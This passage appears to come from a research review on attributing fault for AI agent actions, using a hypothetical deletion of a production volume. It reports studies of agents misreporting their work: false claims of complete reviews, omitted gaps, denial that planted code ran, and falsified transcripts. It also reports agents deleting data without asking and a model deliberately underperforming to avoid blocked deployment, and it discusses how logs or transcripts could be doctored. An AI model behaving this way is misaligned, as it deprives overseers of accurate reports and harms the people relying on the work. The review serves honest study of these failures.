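The machine's owner cannot use the attestation key to sign a false document. If the engineer had modified an attested gateway to insert fake tool calls, the gateway's measurement would no longer match the expected value. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out that the evidence is still only as strong as the TEE and the vendor's attestation system.

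Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest attesting the gateway to make it harder for an operator to bypass the recorder, but leave this to future work. Attestation would need to be combined with a restriction on credentials, since even a genuine gateway cannot record a command that never reaches it.

Attestation also doesn't identify who is using the software. The engineer could type an instruction into an unmodified program, and every check would pass. In the *Proof-of-Guardrail* design, the measurement covers a wrapper containing a safety check but not the developer's agent, which loads afterwards. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) argues that knowing an agent runs on verified hardware isn't enough to govern it. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) tries to attest whether an agent's observed actions fit limits derived from its authorised job. That might show that deleting a production volume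 was outside the agent's task, if somebody had defined the task correctly.

A verifier normally sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as new. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* reports that open-source verification software has a weakness in this protection. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) combines attestation with records of agents' actions, but leaves the hardware-rooted study for later.

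### Public ledgers and independent witnesses

Brömme proposes storing hashes on a blockchain, as do Bindschaedler and colleagues. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare five arrangements and conclude that only a public blockchain spares the parties from agreeing in advance on whom to trust. They made this comparison without building the alternatives. They also treat a transparency log as dependent on its operator, overlooking the protection that outside witnesses give against split views.

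A blockchain still requires some agreement, because the verifier must know which blockchain address belongs to the recorder, and the operator publishes that separately. An operator that secretly ran two recorders under different addresses could later reveal whichever one suited it, although witnesses cannot rule out a second log either. The operator must also keep the original entries, because the blockchain holds only hashes. Someone also has to notice if the operator delays sending hashes, which witnesses can already do.

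Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that protecting 100,000 entries in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum and $2.30 on a network built on top of it. At one entry per second, batching leaves the newest entries unprotected for up to 100 seconds.

For a dispute inside one company, such as the 02:14 incident, a public ledger probably adds little beyond what a few independent witnesses provide. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. A ledger is more useful when agents from two organisations that never agreed on witnesses interact, or when the witnesses might no longer exist by the time of the dispute. Brömme accepts that other systems could serve the same purpose if their trust assumptions are explicit.

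### The privacy cost of complete logs

A recorder that stores full commands and results will also store customer data and passwords, which makes the log a target for theft. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed records can conflict with laws that require organisations to minimise the personal data they hold. They suggest measures such as redaction and encryption, but haven't established which would leave enough detail for an audit.

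The Flight Recorder can encrypt each entry with its own key, so an operator can let an auditor read three entries out of a thousand. However, the software derives those keys from one key per batch, so a court that obtained the batch key could read the whole batch. Deleting an entry's key doesn't make the entry permanently unreadable, because anyone with the batch key can derive the deleted key again.

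Brömme would keep sensitive content in the company's own storage and send out only hashes. High-risk events, such as approvals and privilege changes, could be protected individually and routine messages in periodic batches. If an entry contains only a customer number, however, someone can recover it by hashing every possible number until one matches, unless the recorder adds a secret random value before hashing.

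The objection is therefore partly right. An investigator of the 02:14 deletion would need the command, the volume's identifier, the session and the program that sent the request, but not the contents of the database, so a recorder could leave those contents out. The engineer's instruction is harder to trim, because it may contain private information and also be the best evidence of what led to the deletion.

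### Recording and prevention

Nian and colleagues argue that one gateway can both prevent harm and record it, in reply to the objection that companies should spend their effort on prevention instead of recording. In their test, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks before they took effect, wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, and produced its signed records. A log can also show why the gateway blocked an action, or who overrode the block.

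That shows the two goals are compatible, but the test was small, with 48 attacks that researchers selected, and Nian's group built the tool. A gateway also can't block a harmful action that its rules permit. Many of the agent failures in the catalogues involved no attacker, and the agent often had permission for what it did.

When money or time is short, prevention should sometimes take priority over recording. At PocketOS, a 48-hour delay on deletions would have saved the production volume, which even a perfect record could not have done. But Railway added that delay to its API after the incident, once it knew which route the deletion command had taken.

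## Experiments on whether agents report their own actions truthfully

People who give work to an agent often read only its closing summary. In the 02:14 incident, that summary doesn't mention a deletion. The agent may have deleted nothing, or it may have deleted the volume and not reported it. The more often agents omit or misstate what they did, the weaker the summary is as evidence that nothing was deleted.

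In April 2025 the research group Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have taken actions it never took. Researchers have since measured the problem in many more models.

### OverclaimBench

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, introduced OverclaimBench, a set of five tasks in which an agent must review many files and write a one-page brief. The tasks are a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a security review of a cloud configuration (100), a check on whether a payments service is ready for release (221), a review of mathematical proofs (240), and a planning brief from a software team's backlog (519). In the prompts, the researchers asked agents to report how they had scoped their review and gave them no reason to hide anything.

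The study covered twelve models. Eight proprietary models ran in their makers' own command-line tools, and four with downloadable weights ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs. Each proprietary model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) could hold all the files for any one task, so lack of room doesn't explain why those models skipped files.

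To measure coverage, the researchers listed the lines of text that appear in only one of a task's files. They counted a file as touched if at least one of its unique lines appeared in the output of a tool call, including calls by subagents, which the main agent starts to do part of the job. Seeing only a file's name did not count. This standard is lenient, because an agent got credit for a long file even if a search returned just one of those lines.

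Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). Claude Opus 4.8 compared the agent's final message and saved report in each of these runs with the list of untouched files. It judged that the agent falsely claimed a complete review in 409 runs, did not mention the gap in 213, and admitted it in 152. Smyth and colleagues count both false claims and undisclosed gaps as misleading, which together make up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews.

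| Model | Incomplete reviews | Claimed to be complete | Gap unmentioned | Gap admitted | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 36 | 0 | 25 | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 31 | 8 | 21 | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 35 | 5 | 20 | 66.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 39 | 1 | 13 | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 8 | 54 | 20 | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 42 | 5 | 10 | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 48 | 14 | 13 | 82.7% |
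| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 22 | 12 | 6 | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 42 | 15 | 10 | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 28 | 46 | 8 | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 34 | 22 | 3 | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 44 | 31 | 3 | 96.2% |

In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read all of them in full. Omissions are harder to spot than false claims like this one. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service. This was true, but compiling a file doesn't show the agent its contents, and the agent had not read 85 of the files.

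The measure compares what the agent wrote at the end with what its tools had returned, so it doesn't depend on the agent's intent or the quality of its review. A claim to have read an unopened file is false whatever produced it, and an agent that reads 40 of 100 files and says so isn't misleading anyone, even if it misses every fault. An investigator could compare session 7's summary with its transcript in the same way if the transcript is genuine, which can't be assumed, since some agents in the Hugging Face attack had falsified theirs.

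Each task also contained between one and four planted defects. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. They missed 58.2% of the defects in runs where they falsely claimed a complete review, compared with 32.4% in runs where they touched every file. They missed even more, 76.8%, in runs where they admitted a gap, partly because many of those runs came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to find. A false claim takes away the reader's reason to look again, though it doesn't cause the agent to miss defects.

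In another 1,200 runs with six of the models, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring them reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of those reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents don't improve honesty. However, a user would have received misleading reports in about 31% of all runs with subagents, compared with 46% without them, because fewer reviews were incomplete. Some of the remaining false claims may also have come from a subagent. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without checking them.

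The 80.4% figure applies to long, tedious reviews, not to agents' work in general. The researchers chose large collections of files partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The sorting into claims, omissions and admissions also depends on the judgement of one model, Claude Opus 4.8. When it judged each incomplete run eight times, all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases, which shows that it was consistent but not that it was right.

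### Planted code and an outside monitor

Sometimes even the transcript barely shows what happened. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied such a case in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*. When a program written in Python loads a standard component, called a module, Python may search the current folder before its own library. The researchers put a file with a standard module's name in the agent's folder. When Python loaded that file, planted code in it wrote a harmless marker file, then passed requests on to the genuine module so that the agent's task still worked.

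Fifteen models each had six attempts at a simple data-processing task, for 90 trials in all. The planted file replaced a module that programmers usually load by name in half the trials, and one that other modules load automatically in the rest. A monitor outside the agent's environment recorded each time a file appeared, changed, moved or disappeared.

The planted code ran in 62 trials: 23 of the 45 with a module that programmers load by name, and 39 of the 45 with one that loads automatically. In 49 of the 62, the agent's final report never mentioned the security issue. The agent mentioned it in the other 13, but in three of those it denied that the code had run. Independent records showed that the code had run 2, 6 and 19 times in those three trials.

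Inspecting the files afterwards could also have given the wrong answer. By the end, agents had deleted the marker in six of the 62 trials and overwritten it in four. In another trial the planted code never ran, but the agent saved its own report under the marker's name, so anyone who only checked whether the file existed would have concluded that the code had run. Yang, Lu and colleagues could tell these cases apart because the monitor had kept the marker's full history, which they matched to the times of the agent's commands. The ten deleted or overwritten markers are not necessarily cover-ups, since an agent might delete a stray file just to tidy up.

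When a module loads automatically, the agent's tool call may show only that it ran an ordinary Python script. If session 7 ran a maintenance script that deleted the volume as a side effect, the agent could sincerely report that it had only done maintenance.

An agent's silence about its actions counts against it less here than in OverclaimBench, because the agents were told to process some data, not to describe how they had worked. Three trials per model in each condition are too few to rank the models, although GPT-6 Astra was the only one that never ran the planted code.

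### Reports in everyday use

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions of ordinary work with agents that developers had made public. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done, and kept 16,118 after a second check of the evidence. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, typically by claiming success too early.

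The 22.58% is a share of the 16,118 episodes (about 3,640), not of the 20,574 sessions, each of which can contain several episodes or none. It doesn't measure how often agents' reports are false, because an episode counts only if the developer noticed the problem and complained. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) has the same limitation because it counts failures that users reported. It classifies 679 of them (10.3%) as agents misstating what they had done.

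Between February 2025 and April 2026, objections became less frequent overall, but inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of them. This may reflect the rise in command-line agents in the data rather than a decline in agents' honesty. Inaccurate self-reports account for 26.66% of objections to command-line agents, compared with 20.36% for agents built into code editors. The increase in their share within each group was not statistically significant.

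*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) is a better source for the rate of false reports. Yang, He and colleagues sampled 435 reports without regard to whether anyone had complained, compared each with the earlier part of its transcript, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24%). All the sessions came from public repositories whose developers had agreed to logging, so the rate could differ inside companies.

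Yang, He and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents conceded were wrong after users challenged them. Most (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent reported that production was "deployed and healthy" when the health check had passed on an older version. Only 13 claims (3.8%) misstated whether or when an action took place, or what it changed. This is mildly reassuring for attribution, because establishing who issued a command depends on statements about actions. But users probably notice a broken feature more readily than a command that nobody mentioned.

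Agents routinely leave actions out of their reports. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) matched the final reports of 5,115 sessions to the agents' tool calls and found that a report mentioned, on average, 9.4% of the actions. The typical session contained 59 actions and the typical report made four claims, so the omissions mostly reflect the ordinary brevity of a summary. An agent might be more likely to mention deleting a production database than reading a file. But if the agent in session 7 believed that the volume was unused, the deletion would have seemed routine, and its absence from the summary is weak evidence that the agent didn't do it.

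Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also report that when agents depart from their stated plans, their summaries resemble the plan more than the actions. The scoring method produces part of this pattern. The score is how much of a summary's sequence of steps appears in the plan, minus how much appears in the log. If the log contains the whole plan in order, the score can't be positive, so some correlation between the score and departures from the plan is built in. Checking whether a summary describes a planned step that never happened is still useful.

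### Error, omission and concealment

An agent makes an error when it misunderstands a result or loses track of what it did. An omission is anything relevant that the agent leaves out, for whatever reason. Deliberate concealment means saying something false, or leaving something out, to keep the reader from learning the truth.

OverclaimBench distinguishes between false claims, omissions and honest disclosure, but it can't distinguish error from concealment. An agent that has opened only one of 240 proofs has plenty of evidence in its context that it hasn't read them all, so ignorance is a poor explanation for claiming that it has. But it could have written a standard-sounding sentence about its method without checking whether it was true.

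Smyth and colleagues suggest two explanations based on training, neither of which requires a wish to deceive. Graders may have rewarded convincing reports because they couldn't see whether the work had been done. Or the models may have almost always finished the training tasks because they were easy, so training never distinguished between finishing a task and saying it was finished.

The module-shadowing study can rule out more, because Yang, Lu and colleagues also examined what agents wrote while they worked. The agent commented on the risk in 46 of the 62 trials where the planted code ran, but only 13 final reports mentioned it. In at least 33 trials, therefore, the agent noticed something suspicious and left it out of its final report. It may not have known that the code had run, or it may have considered the matter irrelevant to the user's request. The absence of a comment proves little,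 since some models reveal less of their reasoning than others.

Session logs from everyday use are even less informative. Tang and colleagues could not determine a cause for about half of the inaccurate self-reports.

### Why an agent's explanation is new text

If the engineer asks session 7 why it deleted the volume, the model generates a reply from the conversation so far, including the question, in the same way it generated its earlier messages. It doesn't look up a stored reason. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that such an explanation is unlikely to reflect genuine introspection, because the model has no access to information about how it produced the earlier output.

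If the tool call is in the agent's context, the agent can read it and truthfully say that it issued the deletion. But the investigator can read the same entry, so the agent's answer adds little independent evidence. If somebody has edited the transcript, the agent may explain the edited version. For example, the second administrator could insert a false tool call into session 7's saved record, resume the session and ask the agent why it deleted the volume. The agent might well reply with a detailed apology for a deletion it never issued.

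Some evidence suggests that models have limited access to their earlier internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested this by altering a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. In one experiment, Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into a reply by Claude Opus 4.1, and in the next turn the model said the word was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test but added the idea of bread to the activations from before the reply, and the model accepted the word as intentional.

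The model's answer changed although the visible text was the same, so the model must have drawn on its earlier activations. But the experiment also made the model claim an intention it never had. An ordinary suspect couldn't induce such a false claim this way, since the method requires access to the model's internals. In another experiment, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and identified an inserted idea only about 20% of the time, and Lindsey calls the capacity "highly unreliable". Newer models may be better at this, but an investigator would need evidence of that before treating a model's explanation of its actions as a memory of them.

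### Training agents to admit faults

Developers can also train models to give more honest reports. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that can write a "confession" after its normal answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and mentions any uncertainties. During training, a separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep its reward for the answer and earn another by admitting that it cheated.

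*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why confessions should favour the truth. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a trick. The trick has the higher expected reward. In its confession, however, the model can show exactly how the trick worked, which is easy to verify. If the grader would accept this admission more than half the time, admitting the trick has a higher expected reward than trying to fool the grader again.

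In one experiment, OpenAI deliberately trained a model with a grader that was bad at counting words. The model had to write sentences of set lengths, and it learned to label them with the required word counts instead of meeting those counts. Its answers became less accurate, but its confessions about them became more accurate, even though the same weak grader scored both. By the end, the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

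OpenAI also found that the model sometimes admitted bad behaviour in a confession after hiding it in the answer. Ignorance can't explain those omissions, because the model had enough information to report the problem when its reward depended on honesty. This comes closer to evidence of concealment than anything in OverclaimBench, although a reward that favours silence can produce the same behaviour without a plan to deceive.

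In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the average probability that the model would break an instruction and then not confess was 4.4%. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved properly, so the share of violations that went unconfessed would be higher. If the model broke instructions in a third of cases, for example, about 13% of violations would have gone unconfessed.

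Most of the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, such as when instructions were unclear or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. If session 7 had mistaken the production volume for a test copy, confessions would therefore be of little help, because it wouldn't know it had anything to confess. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer questions honestly without revealing problems nobody thought to ask about. The argument that truth is easier is also weaker when a model reports that nothing went wrong, because verifying that can take as much work as checking the whole task.

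A confession can also describe an action without giving the reason for it. One test checked whether a model would deliberately do badly after learning that scoring above a limit would prevent its deployment. Confessions on this test appeared to get worse with training. Barak and colleagues found that in most of the apparent failures, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it did so to stay below the limit. After an outage, a confession like this could help establish who issued a command without explaining why.

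OpenAI both developed and tested the method, which it calls a proof of concept. An earlier attempt at honesty training seems to have had limited success. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI responded to o3's false claims by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench came out after that change, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were misleading. But OverclaimBench tested ordinary reports, and the models might have admitted the gaps in a separate confession.

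Confession training changes the same weights (learned numbers) that the model uses for its normal work, so it could affect that work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training a separate add-on to report honestly and keeping it off while the model does its main task.

Another approach is to check the agent's report with a separate tool. Yang, He and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the transcript, guided by their list of common reporting errors. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model found only 60% when simply asked to look for them. The automated checker that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried, however, accepted 37 of the 63 claims that a human reader had found unsupported, so they drew no conclusions from its verdicts.

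FaithDetector needs a genuine transcript, whereas a confessing model might in principle detect that someone had altered its transcript. Barak and colleagues point out that the model can draw on its activations from the original task as well as the text. As of January 2026, they had not yet tested whether a model's confessions are more accurate for its own transcripts than for another model's. Such a test would help show whether an agent being framed can distinguish an inserted tool call from one it made.

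## Experiments on how people and AI judges assign fault

An investigator with a genuine transcript still has to decide who was at fault, and so do the managers, customers and jurors who hear about the incident later. Psychologists and legal scholars have studied how people make this judgement, mostly by asking them about invented incidents. These studies can't measure accuracy, because reasonable people disagree about blame, but they can show what influences people's judgements. Researchers testing AI judges usually ask them the narrower question of which mistake made a task fail, and compare their answers with an expert's.

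### Blame when an AI chooses to break the law

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with people in the UK and US. In the first, 50 participants read about a user who told an AI to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated the blame of each on a separate scale from 0 to 100, with a mean of 78.4 for the AI and 45 for the user.

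That result doesn't show a bias against AI, because the user asked for something harmless and the AI chose a crime. The next two experiments varied who chose the goal and the method and then swapped the roles of the human and the AI.

| What participants read | Mean blame for the human | Mean blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks an AI to make money, and the AI decides to hack | 49.7 | 73.7 |
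| A user orders an AI to hack, and it does | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| An AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49.4 | 73.2 |
| An AI orders a person to hack, and the person does | 86.5 | 57.2 |
| An AI asks a person to make money, and the person decides to hack | 93.8 | 25.3 |

Swapping the roles allows a fairer comparison. Participants blamed a person who decided to hack (93.8) more than an AI that made the same decision (73.7), and a person who ordered a hack (86.7) more than an AI that ordered one (57.2). Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to refuse an instruction.

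The fourth experiment added the AI's developer, who had either skipped security tests or ignored their results. Ratings for the user fell, while those for the AI barely changed. The fifth experiment split the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, the user's mean blame was 28.2, compared with 49.7 when the story described a single AI system. These two figures come from experiments with different participants, so the comparison is weaker than one within a single experiment. Still, an incident report that lists the model, the harness and the gateway separately might make the engineer look less guilty, even if the facts about the engineer are the same.

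These results also suggest that an engineer could shift blame to an agent by removing an instruction from a transcript, so that the agent appears to have chosen a deletion itself. In the hacking stories, when the AI chose the hack itself instead of being instructed to do it, the human's mean blame fell from 86.7 to 49.7 and the AI's rose from 47.4 to 73.7. However, Carro and Lagnado told participants exactly who had done what, so no participant had to judge a doctored record. The stories also involved a deliberate crime, whereas an agent might delete a volume by mistake.

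### Jurors who cannot blame the AI

A court cannot order an AI to pay damages. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how people reassign an AI's share of the fault when they have to. They recruited 199 people in the US as mock jurors and gave each two of four invented cases.

One case resembles the 02:14 incident. A shop owner sets up a server and shares it with a neighbour who runs a restaurant, using a single password. The shop owner ignores two emails recommending backups and clear labels. The neighbour gives the password to an AI and asks it to fix the restaurant's slow website. The AI finds the disk full and deletes old order data without asking. Most of the data belongs to the shop, which loses $100,000.

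Jurors first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. Of the 190 who passed the attention check on both cases, 69 (36.3%) gave the AI some fault in at least one. The AI received some fault in 37.1% of the answers about the deleted data. One juror gave it 65% because "it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first". Jurors who saw more of a mind in the AI systems they use every day were hardly more likely to blame the AI in the story.

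Nguyen and colleagues then told everyone that the AI was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three jurors had given identical answers about a leaked manuscript in the first round, but they reassigned the AI's 15% differently:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One juror gave the AI's share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
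| Another scaled up every share | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| The third moved fault to the victim and the user | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%), some of the AI's share of the fault went to the victim or the user. This count rests on the assumption that the company should have inherited the whole share, so it includes jurors who only kept the other parties' shares in proportion. By a stricter measure, which counts only answers that gave the victim or the user more than proportional scaling would, fault shifted in 26 of 95 answers (27%).

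The stricter figure is better evidence of a tendency to blame people, although it doesn't show which way blame moved on average. The experiment also had no control group that repeated the task with the AI still on the list, so some jurors might have changed their answers anyway.

When the AI was no longer on the list, jurors assigned the shop owner an average of 41.2% of the fault for the deleted data. The owner had set up the shared password and failed to make backups, but didn't delete anything or start the AI. People who administer shared accounts may therefore receive substantial blame even when nobody thinks they issued the command.

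### Work by an AI "employee"

Outsiders judged the hacking and data-loss cases, but a third experiment asked managers about work they were supposed to check themselves. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary paper from Boston University and the Boston Consulting Group, surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources and analysed the experimental results of 813 of them.

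Each manager had 20 minutes to look for errors in up to five documents. The researchers told some managers that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents, others that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had written them, and the rest that a human employee called Alex had. The documents were the same in every case. The managers then divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, their organisation's leaders and the AI.

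On average, the label had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. It did have an effect among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisation charts, who made up 23% of those surveyed. Compared with the "AI tool" label, the "AI employee" label changed their results as follows:

- Their accuracy score, which combines errors found with false alarms, fell by 7 points from 44.
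- The share who asked for another review, when an unnecessary request would cost them money, rose by 22 points from 50%.
- The accountability they assigned to themselves fell by 9 points from 51%, and the AI's share rose by 8 points from 19%.

Even in this group, managers held themselves more accountable (about 42%) than the AI (about 27%). Labelling the author a human employee didn't reduce their accuracy, so the word "employee" alone doesn't explain the result.

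BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a notice for an article in Harvard Business Review, gives the same 9- and 8-point shifts in accountability and attributes them to a study of more than 1,200 managers. It omits that the average result was null and that the effect appeared only in a subgroup. Fortune's report, Rogelberg's *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (2026), also omits both findings. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, which covers a later version of the paper, correctly says that the label barely mattered for most managers.

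The subgroup was also small. If it made up 23% of the 813 managers analysed, it had about 190 people, or roughly 60 for each label. Organisations that chose to put agents on the chart may differ from others in ways the researchers didn't measure, although industry, company size and managers' use of AI didn't explain the effect. The result is a good reason to name a responsible person for each agent, but it doesn't show that managers everywhere blame AI for their own oversights.

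### The moral crumple zone

In a 2019 paper, Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator similarly protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. Amazon's explanation of the Cost Explorer outage as "user error" might be an example if Kiro deleted the environment without asking anyone.

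Carro and Lagnado's first experiment counts against Elish's idea, because participants blamed the AI far more than the user. Their results still give the idea some support. When the AI chose both the goal and the hacking, the user received a mean blame of 49.4 despite having done almost nothing wrong. The mock jurors offer more support, since some of them moved the AI's fault to the user or even the victim. In the BCG experiment, the managers were the nearest humans, and those whose organisations listed agents on their charts moved accountability away from themselves.

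Earlier research on cars is also divided. Nguyen and colleagues cite one study in which people blamed human drivers more than automated ones when both made mistakes, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more.

People who know that an AI chose a harmful action often blame it heavily, so the moral crumple zone is not a general rule about how people assign blame. They are more likely to blame a nearby human if the rules exclude the AI or the human gave the order. But these experiments are a limited test of Elish's idea, because participants read a full and accurate account. After a real outage, a company may publish the operator's mistake and leave out its own. Readers could then blame the operator unfairly even if they have no bias towards machines.

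### How to score an AI judge

Reading a long transcript is slow, so researchers have tried having language models do it. Most of this research concerns teams of agents that divide a task among themselves. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) set out the problem in the form that most later work uses.

They ask the judge to find the decisive error. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if a run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the same run with agent $i$'s mistake at step $t$ corrected and the later steps adjusted to follow from the correction. The mistake is decisive if

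$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0.$$

If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest counts as the correct answer. Agent-level accuracy is the share of runs in which the judge names the right agent, and step-level accuracy is the share in which it names the right step.

Suppose three agents, a planner, a checker and an operator, did the work in the 02:14 incident:

1. The planner asks for a list of unused volumes.
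2. The checker lists all the volumes.
3. The checker misreads the dates and reports that the production volume is unused.
4. The planner orders its deletion.
5. The operator deletes it.

The decisive error is the checker's at step 3. Now suppose a judge examines four runs with the same five steps, and in one of them the planner's request was the decisive error:

| Run | Correct answer | Judge's answer | Agent | Step |
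|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Checker, step 3 | Checker, step 3 | Right | Right |
| B | Checker, step 3 | Checker, step 2 | Right | Wrong |
| C | Planner, step 1 | Planner, step 4 | Right | Wrong |
| D | Checker, step 3 | Operator, step 5 | Wrong | Wrong |

The judge's agent-level accuracy is 75% and its step-level accuracy is 25%. For run D, the judge correctly identifies who issued the deletion, but this counts as an error because answers are scored on what led to the failure.

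The correct answer also depends on what each agent is thought to be responsible for. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule, which places the fault with a later agent if that agent was responsible for catching the mistake and missed it. If the planner was supposed to verify the list before ordering a deletion, the fault in run A would lie with the planner at step 4. Two experts could therefore read the same genuine transcript and blame different agents only because they disagree about whose job it was to check.

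### Who&When and later benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failed runs in a benchmark called Who&When. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) reports that 126 came from teams assembled by an algorithm and 58 from a hand-built system called Magentic-One. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the runs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers. The best AI results were 53.5% accuracy in identifying the agent at fault and 14.2% in identifying the step where the fault occurred.

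Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 and recent Claude models on part of Who&When. The best step-level accuracy was 52.4% on the 63 short runs, which averaged 9 steps, and 39.3% on the 28 long runs, which averaged 29. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1% of the long runs. Because there were so few long runs, a single answer can change a score on them by more than three points.

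Zheng and colleagues also found that small models may contain more information about the failure than their answers show. On the short runs, Qwen 7B identified the right step 14.3% of the time with the best prompt. A simple classifier using the model's internal activations identified it 47.6% of the time, though it had an advantage over a prompt because it was trained on labelled failures.

*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) has the judge examine each place where one agent uses another's information and decide whether the receiving agent introduced an error, passed one on or repaired it. In run A, this could distinguish the checker's misreading from the planner's reliance on it. Across five sets of failures, BLADE averaged 66.8% at agent level and 57.6% at step level, the highest averages of the eight methods compared.

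Three of those sets come from Who&When Pro, in which researchers inserted the mistakes. On Magentic-One, BLADE found the right step in 80.9% of runs with inserted mistakes but only 31.0% of runs that failed naturally. Although the tasks also differ, scores on inserted mistakes probably overstate how well a judge would do after a real outage.

Chen and colleagues' benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 naturally occurring failures and gives the judge each agent's inputs as well as its outputs. The best method could also rerun the system from a suspicious step to test whether that step caused the failure.

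| Test | Runs | Best agent-level accuracy | Best step-level accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 2025 | 184 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, short runs (Zheng and colleagues) | 63 | 66.7% | 52.4% |
| Who&When, long runs (Zheng and colleagues) | 28 | 82.1% | 39.3% |
| Who&When Pro, Magentic-One (Guo and colleagues) | 811 | 84.0% | 80.9% |
| TraceElephant (Chen and colleagues) | 220 | 66.7% | 33.3% |

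The rows come from different runs and models, so they can't be used to rank the methods. They suggest that an AI judge can help an investigator decide where to look first, but that it is wrong too often to settle a dispute alone.

When Chen and colleagues withheld the agents' inputs in TraceElephant, one judge's step-level accuracy fell from 30% to 19%. This is a reason to keep the engineer's instruction and the tool results from the 02:14 incident, as well as the agent's messages.

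### Failures without a single culprit

Some failures have no decisive step. In what Reid and colleagues call diffuse causation, many individually reasonable actions combine to cause harm, so an investigator can attribute the harm only to the whole group. They consider it trivial to identify the responsible agent when there is only one, which is true if everyone accepts that an agent did it. The 02:14 incident has only one agent, but the question is whether a person sent the command.

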